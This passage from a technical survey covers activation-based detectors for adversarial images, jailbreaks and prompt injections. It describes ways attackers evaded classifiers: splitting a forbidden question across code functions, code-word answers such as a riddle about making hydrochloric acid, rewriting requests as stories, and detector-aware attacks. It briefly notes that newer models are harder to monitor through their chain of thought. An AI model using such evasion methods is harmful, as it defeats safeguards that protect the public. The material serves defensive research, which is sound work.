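Other researchers had been trying different parts of the network. At one extreme, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, ignored the hidden layers and trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten class scores. They compared it with an earlier detector that puts a threshold on the gap between the two highest scores. The basic iterative method in their tests takes repeated small fast-gradient steps, much like projected gradient descent. On VGG19, one of three networks they tested, the accuracies on balanced test sets were:

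| Attack | Gap between top two scores | SVM on all ten scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 71.6% | 82.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 85.2% | 98.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner and basic iterative, mixed | 67.4% | 89.9% |

The gap between the top two scores works fairly well for detecting each attack alone but badly on the mixture, probably for the same reason the joint linear SVM failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop soon after the answer changes, when the top two scores are still close, whereas 100 steps of the iterative attack push the wrong score far ahead, so no single threshold catches both. An SVM with an RBF kernel can learn a curved boundary, which lets it flag gaps that are unusually small or unusually large.

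The gap did about one percentage point better against the boundary attack, a black-box method that uses only the predicted class. The fast gradient sign method was the hardest to detect on all three networks, with SVM accuracies of 73% to 82%. This is partly because Uelwer and colleagues labelled every altered image as bad, although the classifier still classified about 40% of the images altered by this method correctly. The detector therefore had to recognise failed attacks from the scores as well.

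Raw class scores (logits) can also contain evidence that softmax removes, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found that a normal ImageNet photograph had on average about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one attacked image in a hundred had any. The attacked images still received higher top probabilities, because their other logits had fallen further than the top one. For example, logits of 22, 18 and 17 give a top probability of 0.976, while logits of 12, 4 and 3 give 0.9995.

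Li and Li built their detector on the early and middle layers. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position of the image, so its output is a map with one value per position. They treated those values as a sample and summarised each filter's map by its minimum, maximum and quartiles. They added a measure based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. An SVM can then compare an image's statistics with those of normal images.

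Their SVMs form a cascade, with one SVM per convolutional layer. The first SVM uses statistics from the first layer and accepts images that look clearly normal. The rest go to the second SVM, which uses statistics from the first two layers, and so on. This saves computation because most normal images leave early. On VGG-16, Li and Li could accept more than 80% of them at the first layer. The cascade detects an attacked image only if every stage flags it, so the stages' TPRs multiply. If each of five stages flags 97% of the attacked images it receives, the cascade detects 0.97⁵, or about 86%. If each stage also flags half of the normal images it receives, the final FPR is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

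The cascade's accuracy at detecting an optimisation-based attack that predates the Carlini-Wagner method averaged 83.4% on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and 90.7% on VGG-16. Single layers of AlexNet gave only 57.5% to 79.0%. The AlexNet cascade also reached 97.3% accuracy on images produced by an evolutionary algorithm, though it had never trained on them. These images look like abstract patterns and their statistics differ greatly from those of photographs, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

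Li and Li also built a detector that used the directions in which normal images hardly vary, and its accuracy was above 99%. They dropped it because those directions barely affect the classification, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces and still fool the network. They also found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square often repairs an attacked image once it has been detected. After this averaging, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 73.0% of attacked images, compared with 86.5% for the undamaged originals.

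To compare layers, Carrara and colleagues used a similarity check that finds the 1,000 training images whose activations are closest to the new image's. It weights each by 1/d², where d is its distance from the new image. The predicted class's score is its share of the total weight, and the check flags the image if that score is low. Suppose the only neighbours are a gibbon at distance 1 and two pandas at distance 2. Their weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so a prediction of "gibbon" would score 1/1.5, or 0.67, and "panda" would score 0.33.

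Preprocessing the activations of OverFeat, another early ImageNet classifier, by compressing them to 256 whitened dimensions raised the accuracy at equal error rates from 70.4% to 85.0%. Carrara and colleagues also report results at a stricter threshold, which is closer to how an operator would use the detector. At that threshold, the detector kept more than 98% of correctly classified images and caught more than half of the images from one attack and more than 40% of those from the other. Many of the misses involved classes that look alike. In one, the attack made the classifier label a Greater Swiss Mountain dog as a Bernese mountain dog. Photographs of the two breeds have similar activations even without an attack, so some of the attacked image's neighbours belong to the wrongly predicted class.

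A detector can also be trained to identify the attack. In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors*, Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues standardised the activations at one layer and summarised their distribution in 176 numbers, such as how many values lie far below the normal range. A small neural network trained on these summaries detected 96% of images from 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 7% of clean ones. After the researchers merged attacks that the network often confused, it identified the right group about 93.5% of the time. An operator could use the predicted group to choose a countermeasure, although an FPR of 7% is high for a service that receives mostly clean images.

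### Combining several detectors

Craighero and colleagues noticed that different detectors often catch different attacked images, so they combined three of them in a system called ENAD. The first uses the one-class SVMs described earlier. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for a class and gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images vary little. The third estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image. Each detector produces one score per layer, so four chosen layers give 12 scores, which ENAD combines using logistic regression.

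ENAD was tested on two networks, three datasets and four attacks. Half of the non-adversarial images had random noise added but were still classified correctly, so a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every altered image. ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 settings, counting one tie. The fast gradient sign method was almost always detectable, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect. It repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier to find a very small change that alters the network's answer.

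Craighero and colleagues then set up the detectors using only fast-gradient images and tested them on the other attacks. The ranges below cover the six combinations of network and dataset:

| Attack | ENAD, prepared for this attack | ENAD, prepared for fast gradient sign | One-class SVMs, prepared for fast gradient sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic iterative method | 0.986–1.000 | 0.603–0.996 | 0.942–0.996 |
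| DeepFool | 0.831–0.962 | 0.690–0.886 | 0.751–0.934 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.915–0.992 | 0.817–0.946 | 0.846–0.975 |

The ensemble lost much of its advantage on new attacks, and on the house-number dataset the one-class SVMs alone beat it every time. In the setting where the ensemble scored 0.603, the dimensionality score had an AUROC of 0.315 on the new attack, so it rated most attacked images as less suspicious than good ones. The logistic regression had been fitted on fast-gradient images, where the score was useful, and it weighted the score the same way on the new attack, where its meaning was reversed. Craighero and colleagues suggest combining the scores in other ways, such as weighted averaging, voting or test statistics.

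The ensemble also takes about as long to run as its three detectors combined. Its main idea is still sound for an operator who knows which attacks to expect. On Carlini-Wagner images for one CIFAR-100 network, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.890 for the best single detector.

### Transformers and vision-language models

These early detectors protected convolutional networks with a fixed list of classes. Much recent work concerns vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, and vision-language models, which handle images and text together. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that attacks change which patches receive the network's attention, meaning those that most influence its answer. They then trained a detector for three vision transformers, and its AUROC exceeded 0.95 on all six attacks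 they tried.

CLIP is the best-known vision-language model of this kind. It converts images and captions into vectors called embeddings, and it is trained to give matching pairs similar embeddings. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The developer can change the list of classes without retraining the model. An attacker fools the classifier by changing the pixels so that the image's embedding moves away from that of the right caption.

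*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the older distance measures to these embeddings. Its simplest detector scores a new image by the average distance from its embedding to the ten closest embeddings in a random batch of clean images. On ImageNet, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, this score had an AUROC of 0.997 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. It caught 95% of attacked images with an FPR of 1.6%. A baseline that uses how well the image matches captions had an AUROC of 0.861 and an FPR of 60% at the same TPR.

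They attribute the success to the shape of the embedding space. Clean embeddings vary mostly in a few directions, so they stay near a thin region of the space, while attacks push embeddings in directions in which clean embeddings vary little. They also prove that attacked embeddings are on average farther from random clean embeddings than other clean embeddings are. The proof assumes that attacks move embeddings more than three times as far from the thin region as any clean embedding lies, so it doesn't cover attacks that stay closer.

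Some attacks do seem to stay close. ALBEF, another vision-language model, first processes the image and text separately and then fuses them in further layers. An attacker can aim at the image embedding or at the fused representation. On ImageNet, the AUROCs for ALBEF were:

| Score | Attack on the image embedding | Attack on the fused representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.986 | 0.519 |
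| Density of nearby clean embeddings | 0.968 | 0.668 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, several layers | 0.919 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.999 | 0.814 |

The nearest-neighbour detector uses only the image embedding and is almost useless against the second attack. On image search with TCL, a similar model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.329, well below chance. The dimensionality detector also uses the fused layers and had an AUROC of 0.847 in the same test. In a model with several stages, the detector therefore needs activations from the stage the attacker targets, or from a later stage that depends on it.

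In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a frozen vision-language model to compare each image with 70 general captions about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The captions are unrelated to the classifier's classes. The detector summarises the 70 similarities in 43 numbers. Most describe the average, spread and maximum within each category, and others measure whether related captions get similar scores and whether the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

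Across three datasets, three versions of CLIP and five attacks, this detector had AUROCs of 0.910 to nearly 1 when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on projected gradient descent, its AUROCs on the other four attacks were between 0.901 and 0.998. These transfer results are better than ENAD's, though the networks and attack settings differ too much for a direct comparison. The top softmax probability beat the new detector in 6 of the 45 settings, all on Tiny ImageNet. For a Carlini-Wagner attack on one version of CLIP, its AUROC was 0.995, against 0.917 for the new detector. But it was erratic, with AUROCs as low as 0.583 in other settings.

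The same study shows that a small gain in AUROC can accompany a large gain in TPR at a fixed FPR. On CIFAR-10 images attacked by projected gradient descent, using the full set of features instead of the category summaries alone raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.987, and the TPR at an FPR of 5% from 74.1% to 92.9%. The features that measure stability under small changes made the largest single contribution, but they require the model to process each image four times. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for the nearest-neighbour distance.

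A more drastic option is to change the base model so that attacks become easier to detect. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a detector that measures the activations of one CLIP layer along a single direction. Before the layer's weights were edited, the values for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images overlapped substantially. After the edit, the clean values stayed near zero while the attacked ones became much larger. A trained linear probe might still have separated the images without the edit, because it could choose a better direction. Editing the weights also gives up one of the main advantages of activation-based detectors, that they don't require changing the model.

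These newer detectors are designed to detect attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave real-world image changes, such as bad weather or a different camera, to future work. Gorbett and Blanchard's results on older networks are therefore still more relevant to a single detector that covers both damage and attacks.

The highest recent scores also come from tests in which the attacker ignores the detector. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested attacks also designed to keep the detector's score low. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC for a vision-transformer version of CLIP fell from 1.000 to 0.612. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a similar test with attacks tailored to each detector. Their own detector averaged 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes, while four distance-based detectors averaged between 0.648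 and 0.752.

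## Detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections

A detector for a language model works in the same way as one for an image classifier. The main difference is that builders usually train it to recognise malicious intent or misplaced instructions, because a jailbreak in ordinary English contains nothing that corresponds to blur or altered pixels. Prompts also vary in length from a few words to about a million tokens, and the detector can read the base model's reply as well as the prompt.

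Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described a system built for public use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ checks both the prompt and the reply. Much of Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini probes concerned very long prompts.

### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

Constitutional Classifiers++ protects Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version used two fine-tuned language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the reply without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around it by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program, then asking the model to reassemble and answer the question. Attackers could also ask for the answer in code words. In one example, the model explains how to make hydrochloric acid as a riddle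 about uniting "sun's fire" with "sea's gift", which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Since the drop varies so much between attacks, a better disguise might reduce accuracy very little.

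Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, a single language model that checks the reply together with the prompt while the base model is still writing. It was harder to evade but cost about 50% more to run than the previous pair of classifiers, so Anthropic turned to probes to reduce the cost.

### Training on one label per conversation

Anthropic's probe is a linear detector that uses activations from every layer of the base model at once. For a model with 46 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, it would have about 188,000 weights. It computes a score at every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

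The training labels don't match this task well, because each label describes a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to discuss nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in the opening is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If zₜ is the score at token t, the loss for a conversation is

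w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

and Lₜ is the logistic loss at token t. Suppose the scores at three points are −3, −2 and 4, which gives weights of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997.

| Label of the conversation | Loss at each point | Plain average | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 3.05, 2.13, 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 0.05, 0.13, 4.02 | 1.40 | 4.0 |

If the conversation is harmful, the high score at the third point is enough to detect it, so the weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores before it. In a harmless conversation, that high score is a mistake, and the loss penalises it almost in full. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm ends the reply.

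The scores in this formula are smoothed so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. During training, each score is the average over the last 16 tokens. For example, one token with a score of 8 after fifteen with scores of −1 gives an average of −0.44. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the combination worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

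### Two stages at Anthropic

To compare detectors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then ran the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people Anthropic invites to attack its systems. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data.

The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This was less than the smaller of two language-model classifiers let through and only slightly more than the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The 1.4% may be slightly too low, because an attack counted as blocked even if the probe flagged it late in a harmful reply. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

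Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two language-model classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. The probe seems to detect evidence that a classifier given only the text misses.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the base model writes its response. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without acting on the results.

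The table compares four generations of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
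| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier processed all traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe leaves the other 23%. The probe also sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% before, which brings compute down to about 13% of the third system's total, an eightfold reduction. The rest of the improvement over the exchange classifier came from newer models, a more efficient pipeline and the use of two stages.

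The evidence for better security is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The four systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. The results still suggest that the system that uses much less compute is no easier to break. Its refusal rate was lower than the original pair of classifiers' rate, but slightly higher than those of the two systems in between.

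### Why long prompts defeated the Gemini probes

Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and Kramár and colleagues found that standard probes failed badly at that length. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples, none with long prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long test prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or between whole repositories of harmless code.

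Long prompts dilute the request that a probe needs to detect. A request of 200 tokens makes up 2% of a 10,000-token prompt but only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt. For attention pooling to give those tokens half of the total weight, their q·h values must exceed the others by about 3.9 in the shorter prompt and 8.4 in the longer one. Training a probe only on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap.

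| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
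| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds these scores. Taking a maximum avoids dilution but causes more false alarms. The probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

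They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take the maximum over tokens, much like MultiMax. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Two separate searches led to similar solutions, which makes it more likely that the choice of pooling was the real problem.

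Better pooling helped less against attacks that develop over several turns. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of them, perhaps partly because the training set had only 41 examples. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

Flash's advantage on these harder prompts is a good reason to combine it with a probe, as in the two-threshold system described earlier. That system had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of prompts were sent to Flash in the main text, but about 3% in an appendix. The 3% figure is more consistent with that cost, unless the two figures describe different threshold settings. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than using Flash at every cost level.

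### Instructions hidden in documents

Malicious intent is a poor target for detecting prompt injections. An instruction to translate a paragraph into French is harmless when it comes from the user, but it shouldn't control the model when it comes from a web page. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, therefore treat any task that enters through outside text as an attack, whatever it asks for. Their detector, TaskTracker, compares the model's activations before and after it reads the text:

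change = h(user's task + outside text) − h(user's task)

Each h is the activation vector of the last token at one layer. Before extracting it, TaskTracker adds a sentence that prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, but the sentence is meant to make its current tasks easier to detect in the activations. A logistic regression then classifies the change in h as clean or poisoned. In a small follow-up with one model, the detector did equally well without the added sentence.

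The training attacks were ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, inserted into paragraphs from Wikipedia. The test attacks included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, none of which were in the training set. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for all six models. At the first layer, it was only between 0.62 and 0.83. At the last layer of the largest model, Llama-3 70B, it was 0.933. On a harder private collection with longer documents and several languages, one model's AUROC was 0.934, and it rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

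One test checked whether the detector was only recognising questions. The poisoned texts told the model to answer a question, while the clean ones included the same question in the prose, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" For a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC was 0.577 at an early layer and 0.997 at a later one, so the detector could separate instructions from questions that only appear in the text when it used the later layer's activations.

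It is less clear whether TaskTracker detects the instructions that the model will follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the logistic regression with a learned distance between the two sets of activations. They asked a model to summarise old chat logs, which are full of instructions to a chatbot. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean text, but it fell to 0.54 when the user firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the logs. This suggests that the distance depends on how the model treats an instruction. But the distances were similar for injected tasks that the model carried out and ones that it ignored. An alarm therefore shows that the model has probably registered an instruction, but it does little to predict whether the attack will succeed.

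In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the outside text to a language model without the user's task and apply logistic regression to the last token's activations at one layer. They argue that comparing the text with the user's task can fail when the injected instruction is closely related to that task, such as an instruction to give a wrong answer to the user's own question. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts, some up to 10,000 words long, and 10,000 texts with inserted instructions.

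PIShield had an average false positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. No layer worked well in the version of Llama without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. PIShield therefore seems to rely on the model's learned ability to recognise instructions.

In the same tests, TaskTracker missed 32% of attacks on average and flagged 86% and 71% of clean texts in two collections of long documents. These error rates can be high despite its near-perfect AUROCs because they depend on a threshold, unlike AUROC. TaskTracker was also trained on short paragraphs, so part of PIShield's advantage probably comes from its training data.

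PIShield's FPR could be higher on real email, where many messages contain legitimate instructions such as "please send the form by Friday". Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag legitimate instructions. Even at an FPR of 0.5%, only about one alarm in six would be correct if one document in a thousand were poisoned.

### Jailbreaks in compressed activations

A detector can also compress the activations of many tokens before classifying them. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, stack the activations from one layer into a three-dimensional block, indexed by prompt, token position and unit. They then approximate each entry as a sum of 20 products:

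activation(n, t, i) ≈ a₁(n)b₁(t)c₁(i) + … + a₂₀(n)b₂₀(t)c₂₀(i)

Here n is the prompt, t the position and i the unit. The 20 values of a(n) summarise prompt n, and a small classifier uses them to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak. For a prompt of 200 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the summary reduces about 819,000 activations to 20 numbers.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models, including one that isn't a standard transformer and one whose safety training had been removed. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts became easy to separate within the first few layers of every model. Since this happened even in the model without safety training, the classifier can't depend entirely on a model's tendency to refuse. It may partly be detecting the style of the prompts, many of which contain instructions to play a character or ignore the model's rules.

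The tests don't include jailbreaks produced by automated search, such as GCG and PAIR. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that stops the model from refusing. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a request until another complies. A GCG string looks nothing like a role-playing prompt, so these results don't show that the classifier would detect it.

The paper's headline figures, 78 of 100 jailbreaks blocked and 94 of 100 harmless prompts answered normally, come from an experiment that skipped suspicious layers while the model was running, and they do not measure detection. A jailbreak counted as blocked even if the model produced gibberish. The jailbreaks came from the same public collection as those in the training data, so the experiment is a fairly easy test of how well the method handles new attacks.

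### What a probe costs to run

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of the model in their example adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters adds about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes need less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier. In a two-stage system that runs a probe first and a language model second, nearly all of the added computation therefore comes from the language model.

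Attention pooling also takes little compute. Each head needs only two running totals, one of the weighted scores and one of the weights. Dividing the first by the second gives the current result, without a new calculation over the whole conversation after every token.

The research detectors for prompt injection lose some of this advantage. PIShield puts the outside text in a separate prompt, so a language model has to process that text an extra time. TaskTracker needs two passes, one with the outside text and one without it. In Zou and colleagues' tests, PIShield took 0.033 seconds per text and TaskTracker took 0.519 seconds. Someone using a closed model through an online service can't read its activations, and would have to run a smaller open model just for detection.

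Training can take more resources than running the probe, mainly because of the amount of data. At two bytes per number, the activations for a million tokens take up about 377 gigabytes for all 46 layers, compared with 8 gigabytes for a single layer. Anthropic found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them. Google DeepMind, which reads one layer, recommends saving them to disk.

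### Probes and other monitors in service

Both companies now run probes in public products. Anthropic has continued to test its classifiers for biological-weapons requests. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company ran bug bounties on these classifiers from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and compared the results with those of an automated system for finding jailbreaks. These tests cover whole classifiers, so they don't measure how well a probe works by itself.

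In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that two findings make it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's main concern is misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the detectors in this section look for malicious prompts.

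An alternative to probes is to translate activations into readable text, which Anthropic has trained Claude to do using a method called natural language autoencoders. A linear probe gives a single number for a question its builder chose in advance, whereas a translation can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But the translation may be wrong, a person or another model has to interpret it, and generating it takes far more computation than a probe's weighted sum. Translation may be most useful after something has gone wrong, since Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

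## Testing on sources absent from training

Researchers usually train malicious-prompt detectors on a mixture of public datasets, many of which contain only one class. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, while the Enron corpus consists of ordinary office emails. A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test sets, so a detector can get the labels right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

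Suppose a detector is trained on 5,000 office emails labelled good and 5,000 short harmful requests labelled bad. If it learns only to distinguish emails from short requests, it will score 100% on a random test split. In use, it will miss a prompt injection inside an email and flag a short question about cooking. Keeping all versions of a prompt on one side of the split doesn't prevent this, because emails and short requests still differ in the same way on both sides.

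A leave-one-dataset-out test exposes the problem. The builder trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Gorbett and Blanchard ran a similar test, leaving out one kind of bad image at a time.

### Detectors trained on one malicious source

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained SVMs on the last-layer activations of seven base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, taken at the last token of each prompt. Each SVM learned to separate Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, from one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98% in every case.

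They then tested the SVMs on datasets absent from training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them equals the true positive rate, which ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench. On Dolly, whose prompts are harmless, the SVMs had a false positive rate of 5% to 21%. The SVMs did worse on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the 8-billion-parameter one.

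Six of the seven SVMs trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's malicious ones. The SVM for Gemma-3-27B, for example, flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Flagging prompts at random would have done better, so a badly placed threshold probably isn't the whole problem.

Grammar may be part of the explanation. Both malicious training datasets consist largely of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". An SVM that had learned to associate questions with malice would classify most of AdvBench as benign.

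### What the detectors had learned

Wang and colleagues ran three tests to find out what the SVMs relied on. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short phrase occurs. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, mostly above 95%, so the datasets are easy to tell apart by vocabulary. This doesn't prove that the SVMs used vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same answers from different evidence.

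Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". SVMs that had caught nearly all the originals flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in other sentence patterns, the SVMs labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. They conclude that the SVMs had learned the phrasing of malicious prompts rather than their meaning.

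The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than the earlier false alarms, because SVMs trained on a single malicious source tend to pass prompts unlike their training data, harmful or not. Rephrasing makes prompts less like that data. Testing the SVMs on rephrased versions of the harmful originals as well would have shown whether they could still detect them.

The last test used harmless questions from XSTest, a collection built to reveal models that refuse too much. The questions contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill (stop) a running Python program. The SVMs flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

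Changing the classifier or the layer helped little. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units matched the SVM's 99.0% on familiar data, but all three correctly classified only about 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites. With activations from the first, middle or last layer of three base models, the SVMs detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench.

Yet the base models could make the distinction between malicious and harmless prompts that the SVMs had failed to extract. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets.

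*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect of vocabulary: AUROCs fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. That is far worse than chance, so the remaining text must have led the detectors to usually score malicious prompts below benign ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) also found the same weakness in detectors that use activations to spot facts a model has invented.

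A probe can become less dependent on words if its harmful and harmless training examples share a vocabulary. XSTest pairs each type of harmless question with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on these contrasting questions for four base models. On types of question left out of training, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

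Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from other sources. On OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

### Leaving out one dataset of many

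Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on a far more varied collection of 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless emails and instructions. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then left each of the resulting 17 out of training in turn. Six of the 17 are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless.

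The detector was a logistic regression on one layer's activations at a single token near the end of the prompt. The AUROCs combine the scores from all the left-out datasets:

| Base model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
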